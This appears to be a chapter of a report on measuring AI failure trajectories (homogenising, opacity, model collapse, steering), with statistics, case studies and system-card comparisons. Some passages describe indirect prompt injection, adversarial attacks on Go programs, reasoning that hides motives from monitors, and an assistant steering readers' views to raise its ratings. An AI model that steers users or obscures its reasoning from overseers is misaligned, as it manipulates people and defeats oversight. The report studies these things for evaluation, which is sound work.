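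Suppose the developer randomly assigns readers to three groups. After six months, 40% of readers with no assistant support the railway, compared with 46% of those with an assistant that wasn't trained on ratings and 55% of those with one that was. The 6-point gap between the first two groups may come from learning, persuasion or a bias that both versions of the assistant share. The further 9 points come from training on ratings. If supporters of the railway also press thumbs-up more often, the shift has raised the assistant's score, as steering would.

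Training on ratings might also have made the explanations clearer, and better-informed readers might favour the railway. To check this, the evaluator can quiz all three groups on the facts, then give them the same full account of the arguments. If readers of the rating-trained version know no more than the others, and the 9-point gap closes once everyone has read the full account, the gap probably came from what the assistant left out.

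## Response to disturbance: brittleness and slow recovery

An evaluator can also test a system by disturbing it and measuring how far performance falls and how long recovery takes. The disturbance could be rewording a question, cutting off a news source or taking the assistant away from some readers for a month.

### The fall and the recovery

*Brittleness* is a large loss of performance after a small change in input or conditions. Suppose the news assistant answers 92 of 100 questions about the railway correctly, and the evaluator then repeats the questions with the name of the line misspelled. The assistant is brittle if its score falls to 60, but not if it falls only to 90.

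A disturbance chosen by an adversary can do more damage than a random one. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to game-playing agents. In one family of simplified poker games, this did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Testing only with random disturbances can therefore make a complex system look much sturdier than it is.

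A language model with fixed weights has no measurable recovery time, because its answers return to normal as soon as the evaluator stops misspelling names. Recovery takes time only if the disturbance has a lasting effect on the system, for example through retraining or users' habits. Suppose a news assistant receives no court reports for a month, and its accuracy on court cases falls from 80% to 50%. Once the reports resume, accuracy might be back at 78% after one round of retraining, or still at 60% after six. An undisturbed copy provides the baseline, since court cases might have become harder in the meantime.

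The evaluator needs to measure both how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover, because the size of a fall doesn't determine how long it lasts. Some systems don't recover at all. In *When Actions Disappear*, the attacked agents didn't regain their performance even with extended training, and the same attack also worked on other agents.

### A disturbance for each trajectory

An evaluator can look for homogenising by giving many systems the same altered inputs. Suppose ten rival news assistants each fail on 20 of 100 altered questions. If their failures were independent, at least half of the assistants would fail together on about 3 of the questions. If at least half fail together on 15, they share a weakness. As with error correlation, some of the excess may only mean that certain questions are hard for everyone. Giving people the same questions helps to check this, because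 a question that most of the assistants but hardly any people get wrong isn't hard in general.

To test for collapse, a developer can disturb the system with a sudden run of rare cases, such as 200 questions about small-town courts. The developer then adds a fixed number of real court reports to the next round of training and measures how much accuracy recovers. The amount of recovery is informative because, among Zhang's language models, described earlier, the same small amount of real data helped a model from an early generation much more than one from a later generation.

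Editors can test for opacity by predicting which of 100 altered stories will change rank. If the printed reason for a top story is the number of people affected, halving that number should lower its rank. As in the earlier prediction test, a second group makes predictions without seeing the printed reasons, to show whether the reasons help.

The developer can look for steering by removing the assistant from randomly chosen readers for a month and comparing them with readers who keep it. A quick change in what they read suggests the assistant mainly affected what they saw, while a slow change suggests it affected their habits. In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, reliance fades by 5% a round once the advice stops, so it halves in about 14 rounds. But a lasting change in readers' views can also come from learning, and readers who switch to a similar assistant haven't really been without one.

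### Critical slowing down

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a system moves into a different state, often one that is hard to leave. Near some tipping points, the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) illustrates it with a ball in a well. As the well becomes flatter, the ball takes longer to roll back after a push.

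Suppose the share of court stories in the news assistant's output varies around a normal level. When the share drops, readers who care about courts complain, and the next retraining brings it partly back. If those readers gradually leave, the pull back to normal weakens. Let xₜ be the distance from the normal level in month t. The simplest model is

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ,

where φ is the share of the distance that remains after a month and ε is new random variation with variance σ². At φ = 0.5, half of any shortfall remains a month later. At φ = 1, nothing brings the share back.

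φ is also the correlation between one month's value and the next, known as the *lag-1 autocorrelation*. The variance V follows from squaring both sides of the equation and averaging. The new variation is unrelated to the current value, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² / (1 − φ²).

| φ | Months for a deviation to halve | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
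| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the monthly disturbances are no larger. The method is attractive because a developer could detect slower recovery from ordinary records, without disturbing the system or knowing what the tipping point is.

Autocorrelation takes many readings to estimate. With 24 monthly readings, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18, so two years of data aren't enough to reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.7.

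### The evidence from ecology

Ecologists and climate scientists have tested the method most thoroughly. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) describe earlier findings that autocorrelation rose before major climate changes in the distant past. They also cite supporting evidence from experiments and models, but conclude that the method is not yet a dependable forecasting tool.

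Testing only records that end in a collapse can make any warning sign look reliable. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) therefore included stable records too in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They analysed long series of plankton counts from nine lakes, first looking for abrupt changes of the kind that slower recovery should precede. They found only four, each in a different lake.

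Most indicators then did no better than chance at telling those series from the rest. The best approach combined several kinds of plankton and classified 71% of yearly series correctly, but the 95% interval ran from 47% to 87%, so even this result could be chance. The classic approach, which tracks one kind of plankton in a moving window, was right 29% of the time on yearly data. These figures are biased upwards, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the data processing that worked best on the lakes that did change.

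A machine-learning model in the same study caught 92% of the monthly series heading for a transition but wrongly flagged 80% of the others. The study had 44 series of the first kind and 242 of the second. At those rates, about 40 of the model's 234 flags would be correct, or 17%. Flagging series at random would give 15%.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, comparing five honeybee hives that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated hives that survived. The table shows how well the trend in each indicator separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

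| Trend | Daily average temperatures | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. The plain average did best, with a score of 0.66, but ten hives are too few to show that this is better than chance. Temperature was also an imperfect measure of colony strength, since it sometimes held steady while the number of bees fell.

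The colonies may still have been recovering more slowly despite this failure. In the researchers' mathematical models, colonies recover more slowly as they approach collapse. But one-year simulated records showed no lasting significant trend, however often the researchers sampled them, and a trend took about 1,600 days to emerge. That figure is specific to bees, but AI developers have a similar problem because they may replace a model long before they have enough readings of it.

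### Missed tipping points and false alarms

Some abrupt changes have no warning signs of this kind, even in perfect data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe systems that a single large shock pushes past the threshold, and others in which conditions change faster than the system can follow, as would happen if a developer replaced the news assistant's reward overnight. They also describe systems that recover faster as they approach the threshold, so that variance and autocorrelation fall.

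Truong and Truong (2025) argue in *Entropy Collapse* that recursive training is one of the systems that collapse without warning. In their model, each generation raises every option's share to a power α, rescales the shares and mixes in a fraction β of new data spread evenly over the options. Diversity drops suddenly once α exceeds 1/(1 − β). They conclude that a sudden drop rules out slower recovery beforehand.

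Their own equations contradict this. When all the options are equally common, each generation multiplies a small departure by (1 − β)α, which corresponds to φ. With β = 0.003, this factor is 0.90 at α = 0.9 and reaches 1 at the threshold, so departures fade more slowly as α approaches the threshold, however large the later drop. A better reason to expect no warning is that Truong and Truong calculate that the settings in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments on model collapse were past the threshold from the start. If so, there was no approach to detect.

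Measuring the wrong variable can also hide the signal. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a system described by its position and its speed. Near the tipping point, the autocorrelation of the position approaches 1, but the autocorrelation of the speed doesn't. Similarly, a developer who records only the monthly change in court coverage might miss a slowdown that the level of coverage would reveal.

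A one-off event, such as an election, can cause a false alarm by raising the variance for as long as it stays in the measurement window. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) therefore recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation rise together. This check doesn't rule out every false alarm, because both can also rise when outside disturbances become more persistent (*Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, 2026). For example, if big stories start to stay in the news for months instead of weeks, the assistant's output will vary more and change more slowly, even if the assistant recovers as well as before.

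### Warning signs with a fixed allowance of false alarms

David Mullett, an independent researcher, compared warning signs in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*. To make the comparison fair, Mullett decided before testing to accept only detectors that flagged between 3% and 7% of the cases in which nothing went wrong.

The market data consisted of 16 two-hour segments from the volatility shock of February 2018 and the trading halts of March 2020, plus 38 control segments. For the recommender, Mullett replayed the film ratings of 40,339 people through a simple program. A case counted as a collapse if, after 50 steps, the program had not found films that the person was known to like. This happened for 35,584 people. Mullett tested six standard detectors, including variance and autocorrelation, and a new one. None qualified on either data set.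 The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Data | Controls flagged | Collapses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | Markets | 13% | 6% |
| Permutation entropy (irregularity in the order of values) | Markets | 37% | 25% |
| Matrix profile (unusual stretches of data) | Recommender | 1.4% | 11% |
| Mullett's detector | Both | 0% | 0% |

On the markets, the two standard detectors flagged controls more often than real events, so they are useless there. The recommender result is less negative. Matrix profile flagged collapses about eight times as often as controls and failed because it raised too few false alarms, so a slightly more sensitive setting might have passed. The market test was also very strict, because a detector could pass only if it flagged exactly two of the 38 controls.

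Mullett's detector checks for growing amplification of disturbances, persistence of recent states and falling diversity occurring together. At a length of 50 steps, all three differed in the expected direction between people for whom the recommender collapsed and the others, but only by 0.08 to 0.17 standard deviations. At 40 steps, the difference in amplification reversed, and at 60, the differences in persistence and diversity disappeared.

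The pattern also appeared in perplexity figures that Mullett read off a published graph of recursive language-model training. But the only control was the original model, and every later generation counted as part of the collapse, so this comparison can't show that the pattern appears before the collapse begins.

### Go programs that lost to unusual play

Good average performance can hide extreme brittleness. By 2022, the best programs for the board game Go were far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained an adversary to exploit one of them, KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version, mostly by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Yet amateurs easily beat such adversaries, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

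One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and used it without computer help to beat a range of superhuman programs. The programs therefore shared a weakness that people don't have. Giving many systems the same altered input is meant to reveal such shared weaknesses.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three repairs. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after the adversary was trained further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, it won 92% of games. The second repair alternated between training an adversary and training the program to resist it. After nine rounds, the latest adversary still won 90% of games, or 42% when the program searched much further before each move. The third repair was a new program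 built on a different kind of neural network, and it lost to the same style of attack.

A high score against known attacks may therefore show only that the developer has dealt with those attacks. Tseng and colleagues also measure how much computing power it takes to train an adversary that beats the program. An increase can show that a repair has helped even if the program can still be beaten, and a developer could track this measure from one version to the next.

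### GPT-6 Astra and prompt injection

Language models have a comparable weakness in *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads on a user's behalf. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks in its internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same 3.77% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

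OpenAI used the same general kind of automated attacker in both training and testing, so the Go results are a reason to look for a more independent test. The security company Gray Swan provided one, using 1,810 attacks from its public contests. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is still a clear improvement, but it is about threefold, compared with eighteenfold in OpenAI's test. The two tests count failures differently, so the choice of attacks may explain only part of the difference.

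Both tests use a single kind of disturbance, hostile instructions in material that the model reads. A news assistant could resist every such instruction and still give wrong answers to honest questions about small-town courts, or fail on the same misspelling as its rivals. This resistance also doesn't show how quickly readers' habits would change if they lost the assistant, and it doesn't make the model's decisions easier to follow. Astra resists these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its written reasoning gives a monitor less useful information.

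## Telling the four apart by reading the indicators together

The table shows how six readings should move under each trajectory and under harmless improvement. Cells marked E have evidence from an experiment or a real system. Cells marked D follow only from the definitions and from how the trajectory is thought to work.

| | Output variety | Errors shared with other systems | Accuracy on rare cases | Monitorability | Difference from untreated users | Recovery after a disturbance |
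|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenising | Falls, even among correct answers (E) | Rises if rivals train alike (D) | Steady (D) | Often higher (E) | Little or none (D) | Normal (D) |
| Opaque | No fixed change (D) | No fixed change (D) | Steady (D) | Falls (E) | Little or none (D) | Normal (D) |
| Collapsing | Falls, rare items first (E) | Rises if systems share training text (D) | Falls before the average does (D) | No fixed change (D) | Little or none (D) | Weaker with each generation (E) |
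| Steering | Falls if users' requests narrow (D) | No fixed change (D) | Steady (D) | Falls if the reasoning omits the motive (D) | Grows (E) | Slow or absent (E) |
| Harmless improvement | Falls overall, holds among correct answers (E) | Can rise (E) | Steady or higher (D) | No fixed change (E) | Users know more (D) | Normal (D) |

Only ten of the thirty cells are supported by evidence, and much of that evidence comes from small models or a single study. The most important gap is the lack of evidence on how collapse affects accuracy on rare cases. The experiments on recursive training showed rare items disappearing, but they didn't measure how well each generation answered questions about rare subjects.

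The table shows which way a reading should move, but not how early. De Negri and colleagues tested detectors on different layers of a language model (the successive stages of its computation). The detectors separated failed responses from healthy ones almost perfectly at every layer, but their score for early warning was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

The recovery column assumes that someone deliberately disturbs the system. Looking for slower recovery (critical slowing down) in ordinary records is less dependable. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show these warning signs but never reach a tipping point.

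### Homogenising or early collapse

Answers about the village can disappear whether a system is homogenising or collapsing. Homogenising can make rare cases rarer even without recursive training. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that concentrates on the most common patterns in its data and so mentions male nurses and same-sex couples even less often than they appear in the data.

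Asking the assistant about something it no longer mentions unprompted, such as the village, distinguishes homogenisation from collapse. If it has only homogenised, it still answers correctly, whereas a collapsing assistant gives a wrong answer or none.

Post-training seems to leave much of this ability in place. Karouzos and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 models 16 attempts at each school mathematics problem. Every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once, including the final models, whose 16 answers had almost no variety left. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions with many valid answers. A single answer covered about 6% of the valid ones, but when the models could list up to 100 answers, a small Llama model covered 92% and GPT-4o covered 93%.

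However, asking a model for variety doesn't always restore it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories from base models with stories from models trained to follow instructions. The trained models' stories remained much less varied even when the researchers had them brainstorm first or write several different stories at once. A loss of variety that persists despite such requests therefore isn't proof of collapse, because post-training can also cause it.

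Developers can tell this pair apart by measuring accuracy on direct questions about rare cases, scored against records from outside the training loop. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that leaderboards seldom break results down by subgroup, so developers usually have to build such a test themselves.

A low score on rare cases suggests collapse only if an earlier version of the model scored higher, because a model can be bad at rare cases from the start. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested language models on diagnosing rare diseases. Accuracy was highest for diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in 100,000 and fell almost to zero for the rarest. A search tool that matched patients' symptoms did nearly as well on the rarest diseases as on the others, so those cases weren't impossible to diagnose.

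The definition of "rare" also has to stay fixed. In the same study, counting diseases of unknown prevalence as less rare would have lowered accuracy in the less-rare group from around 40% to about 19%, which would have hidden much of the gap.

### Steering or ordinary preference change

People's preferences change for reasons other than AI. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that they shift with age, money worries and hunger, and that people often come to value an option more because they chose it. The wording and order of survey questions can also affect the answers. So even if readers' views changed after they used the news assistant, we can't tell whether it steered them without a randomly assigned comparison group.

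The best evidence on steering comes from an experiment on the social media platform X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. The table shows the change in percentage points from switching feeds, compared with people who stayed on their existing feed.

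| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The difference isn't due to a lack of data, because about three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after it was switched off.

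This result exposes a weakness in the withdrawal test, in which a developer takes the assistant away from some existing readers. If the influence lasts, readers who lose the assistant will look the same as those who keep it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that it never influenced anyone. Separating steering from ordinary change therefore requires a randomised comparison that begins when people first use the system.

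The people who began on the chronological feed had opted out of the default, so they may respond differently from other users. The algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't show that the change in opinions caused the rise in engagement, so the experiment doesn't establish steering in the full sense.

Even a change that a system causes may be welcome. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation and draw attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. A developer could ask new readers whether they want to become more interested in politics, local news or science. The developer could then distinguish readers who moved toward politics after asking for help with it from those who did so despite wanting to read less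 of it.

### Steering that makes people more alike

Steering can also look like homogenising. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. When content was random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. Someone who looked only at what users watched would have seen variety fall, and might have blamed a narrow range of recommendations instead of the recommender's effect on users' preferences.

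Comparing the variety of users' own requests with that of a randomly assigned group without the system distinguishes steering from homogenisation. Steering narrows those requests, while the system's answers to a fixed set of questions can stay as varied as before.

Steering doesn't have to make people more alike. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, all the users started with similar preferences, and there were two regions where users were easier to predict. A more mixed population might have split between them. On X, the algorithm moved opinions without a detectable effect on how much Democrats and Republicans disliked each other. A developer who watches only for falling variety could miss steering in either case.

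### What opacity does to the other readings

When people can't follow a system's decisions, the other indicators become harder to interpret. Suppose the news assistant and a rival give the same wrong opening date for the railway. If both show their reasoning, an editor may find that they relied on the same outdated press release. Without the reasoning, the editor can't tell a shared source from a coincidence. An editor who can't see why the assistant promotes political stories also has to wait for an experiment to show whether ratings are the reason.

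Opacity also raises the cost of checking answers. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models when people stop checking whether a piece of work reflects real human learning. Checking is worthwhile only if

g × Δq ≥ c,

where g is how reliably a check tells good work from bad, Δq is the difference in value between them and c is the cost of a check.

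The same reasoning applies to the assistant's court reports. Suppose a good report is worth €100 more than a bad one and a check costs €30. At a reliability of 0.4, a check is worth €40, so the editor keeps checking. If the assistant stops showing its sources and reliability falls to 0.2, a check is worth only €20, so a cost-conscious editor stops checking. The newspaper then has no accuracy figures for rare cases, just when it has less reason to trust the reports.

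Cao cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained invented citations that three to five reviewers had missed. Courts, by contrast, punish lawyers who file invented citations, and Cao argues that these penalties make checking worth the effort.

A randomised comparison of readers and a test against court records both still work without access to the assistant's reasoning, although someone has to pay for them.

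### An invented assistant over four quarters

The figures below are invented. They describe a news assistant that its developer randomly gave to 1,600 new readers and withheld from 1,600 others. Variety is the effective number of different answers in a fixed-size sample.

| Invented reading | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share | 78% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Variety of answers to readers' own questions | 24 | 21 | 17 | 14 |
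| Variety of answers to fixed questions | 19 | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Errors shared with rivals, after adjusting for difficulty | 12% | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| Correct answers to 200 questions about court cases | 71% | 69% | 72% | 70% |
| Monitorability (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Readers who mostly read politics, minus the comparison group (points) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The variety of answers to readers' own questions has fallen by about 40%, even though the share of thumbs-up ratings suggests steady progress. Homogenising, collapsing or steering could explain the fall.

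In the other rows, answers to the fixed questions are as varied as ever, so the assistant hasn't homogenised. Accuracy on court cases has changed by less than the roughly three points that chance typically produces with 200 questions, so there is no sign of early collapse. But readers with the assistant have moved steadily toward politics compared with readers without it. Chance typically produces a gap of under two points between groups of this size, so the 3-point gap in the second quarter could be luck, but the 9-point gap in the fourth almost certainly isn't.

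This kind of influence is steering only if it raises the score. The developer would have to check whether people who mostly read about politics give a thumbs-up more often than others. If they do, steering is the best explanation.

Monitorability has also fallen by about a third, so the assistant is becoming opaque. The developer can't rely on its written reasoning to reveal whether it promotes politics to get better ratings. Comparing it with a version that was not trained on ratings would be a better test.

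### A model in which people and AI drift together

The invented case depends on readers who haven't been influenced by AI. Such a comparison may become harder to find if people and models adapt to each other. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe this process with three quantities: people's cognitive capacity H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of models M. Their rates of change are

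dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M.

Here u is the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, A is AI-generated content, which grows with u and M, and S is synthetic training data, which grows with A. The r terms represent outside help, such as education, data curation and technical innovation, and the other letters are positive constants. People lose capacity as they rely more on AI, the data get worse as people contribute less, and models then learn from worse data.

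In simulations, Wu and colleagues found three patterns. Human capacity, data quality and the models can all improve together, all three can settle at an acceptable level, or human capacity and data quality can decline while the models level off with little diversity. In the last case, the researchers expect the models' output to move closer to what people write but further from reality, because people's writing is drifting too.

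Suppose that 20% of the objections in the official railway file concern the village. At first, 18% of readers' posts and 10% of the assistant's answers mention it. Three years later, the figures are 5% and 4%. The gap between the assistant and the file has grown from 10 points to 16, while the gap between the assistant and its readers has shrunk from 8 points to 1. A developer who uses current human writing as the baseline would see an improvement and miss the decline, so the comparison has to include older writing or records of the events.

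Wu and colleagues call the model conceptual and don't claim to have validated it. Its equations don't support one of their main claims, that the system tips into decline when reliance passes a critical threshold. When people hand over a fixed, nonzero share u of their thinking, the equations have a single steady state, which is always stable. Human capacity at that state is (a(1 − u) + r_H)/(bu), which falls steeply but smoothly as u rises. With a and b equal to 1 and no outside help (r_H = 0), it is 3 when people hand over a quarter of their thinking, 1 at a half and 0.33 at three quarters. The claim that models move toward people and away from the world is an interpretation, because the equations track amounts and contain no distributions.

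The model still leads to testable predictions. One is that people's own writing becomes less varied as they rely more on AI. Another is that models trained on recursive data get worse on unfamiliar material while their scores on familiar material hold steady.

### One process or several

Wu and colleagues treat human and model decline as a single process. Truong and Truong argue more broadly that model collapse, rigid institutions and the loss of genetic variety are all cases of "entropy collapse", in which feedback favours common options faster than new ones arrive. They also argue that weakening the feedback afterwards doesn't restore diversity, so only prevention works.

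Their evidence for this is uneven. They tested the theory on a tiny language model with a vocabulary of 50 items, and by their own account the match with genetics is approximate and the match with economics only qualitative. Their theory also allows for a second kind of system, in which variety declines gradually and can recover. Zhang's badly degraded language models improved a great deal after retraining with 10% real data, so late repair has worked at least partly in practice. The theory also tracks only how evenly options are spread, so it can't be used to distinguish a model that has stopped making mistakes from one that has lost information about the village.

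A looser version of the one-process view concerns causes. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers optimise AI as if the world won't react to it, and that the reactions then undermine what the AI has learned. In their hypothetical example, junior radiologists learn from an AI's annotations while senior ones lose the habit of reading scans unaided. Doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, the AI learns from the confirmations, and diagnoses become less varied. This loop combines changes in people, narrowing and degraded data.

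The failures should be treated separately because a remedy for one can leave another untouched. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes model collapse, which is a loop in the data, from a wider loop that runs through people's behaviour. Developers can protect their training data by keeping old human text, filtering out synthetic text and paying for new writing, but these measures don't make people's decisions independent of AI again. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* describes model collapse itself as a spectrum of behaviours.

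The measurements also support treating the four failures separately. Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in post-training, without being trained repeatedly on its own output. X's algorithm changed opinions without a model having to degrade. But the failures can still cause one another. Cao argues that if AI output drives skilled people out of the market, later models will have less human work to learn from, which makes model collapse more likely. It makes sense to measure and repair the four separately, but not to assume that their warning signs are independent.

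### How often an alarm is right

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when harmful updates are rare. If 1% of 10,000 updates start a harmful trajectory, an indicator with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the 100 harmful updates and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

If the developer adds a second, independent indicator of the same quality and acts only when both go off, it catches 81 of the harmful updates and wrongly flags about 25 of the harmless ones. About 77% of these joint alarms are right, but the developer misses 19 harmful updates instead of 10. Acting when either indicator goes off would catch 99 harmful updates, but only about 9% of those alarms would be right.

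Independence here means that, among harmless updates, a false alarm from one indicator doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and that the same holds for correct alarms among harmful updates. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* makes the same point about medicine, where repeating a test for a rare disease eventually gives a clear answer only if the results are independent in this sense.

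The independence fails when indicators share another cause. *Latent Class Analysis* gives the example of urogenital schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection that can cause traces of blood in the urine. Someone with blood in the urine for another reason may test positive on two urine tests without having the infection. For the news assistant, an election could similarly make answers less varied and readers more interested in politics in the same month.

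*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* shows how to include this dependence through the correlation ρ between the two tests. If each indicator has a false-alarm rate f, the chance that both give a false alarm is

f² + ρf(1 − f).

The same formula with sensitivity in place of f gives the chance that both catch a harmful update. The results for the 10,000 updates are as follows.

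| Correlation ρ | Harmful updates flagged by both | Harmless updates flagged by both | Joint alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 72 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 119 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two indicators nearly triples the number of false joint alarms. A second measure of variety calculated from the same embeddings as the first would add little. Accuracy on court cases and a randomised comparison of readers make a better pair, since few harmless events would disturb both. The developer can check whether two indicators are independent by running both on updates already known to be harmless. If they are, both should go off on about 25 of every 10,000 updates.

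Ecologists have found that adding a second kind of indicator can help. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* combined signs from population counts with signs from the organisms' traits. With a loose threshold, more than half of the warnings tested were false positives, with or without the traits. With a stricter threshold, the false-positive rate was about 10%, and adding the traits reduced false alarms and increased correct ones.

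The 1% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 10% of updates started a harmful trajectory, a single alarm from the same indicator would have about a two-in-three chance of being correct.

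## What current evaluations and monitoring record

The developer of the invented news assistant had seven readings for every quarter. For real assistants, OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results in *system cards*, long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic (2026) also publishes shorter summaries on its Transparency Hub website.

The table compares OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. "None" under OpenAI means that the card's chapters on training, safety, robustness, health, factual errors and alignment contain no such measurement, and "None" under Anthropic means that the two summaries contain none. Anthropic's full cards contain more than the summaries, and either company may have unpublished figures.

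| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Can readers compare releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variety | None | None, but one test checks whether political answers acknowledge other views | Only on the political test |
| Errors shared with other systems | None | None | No |
| Accuracy on rare cases | Errors in conversations that users had flagged, not sorted by rarity | Questions on 41 subjects, not sorted by rarity | Overall accuracy only |
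| Share of synthetic training data | None | Mentions synthetic data but gives no share | No |
| Monitorability | Tests with three kinds of monitor | Whether a monitor catches a harmful side task, with the reasoning visible or hidden | Yes, for models in the same comparison |
| Drift after release | Monitors live tool use for misbehaviour, but gives no readings over time | None | No |
| Effects on users | Replies to simulated users in conversations about emotional reliance | Eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery, in about 4,100 simulated sessions | Yes, for the model's behaviour only |
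| Response to disturbance | Success rate of prompt injection | Success rate of prompt injection | Yes, but without recovery times |

Apart from OpenAI's live monitoring, all these tests took place before a release, so they produce new readings only when a company releases or updates a model. Anthropic dated one card 1 September 2026 and the next 22 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update to two models and another addendum on 29 October. If a developer does not update a popular model for a year, the tests produce no new readings in that time, even if the people who use the model change a great deal.

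In November 2026, the company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The safety chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers weapons, loss of control, hacking, prompt injection and child safety, and includes outside testing before release. Anyone with enough computing power can measure how varied Beam's answers are and keep an unchanged copy for as long as they like. But Reflection can't observe what people do with copies they run themselves, which makes it harder for the company to measure Beam's effects on users.

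### Comparing one release with the next

OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with Astra's, because its policies, graders and test questions change. It therefore reports figures for Astra and some older models side by side, though the figures for older models may come from later versions than those first launched. Readers can compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they can't combine this card's figures with those in earlier cards to build a long trend.

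Changing how a test is scored can reverse a trend. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, so OpenAI now deducts points for answers over 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones.

| Model | Average length, in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
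| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 ranks best of the three before the adjustment and worst after it. OpenAI publishes both columns, so readers can see that the adjustment changes the ranking.

OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to the card. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because the original test had a configuration error. It had earlier removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded. Such a log lets readers tell whether a score changed because the test changed or because the model did.

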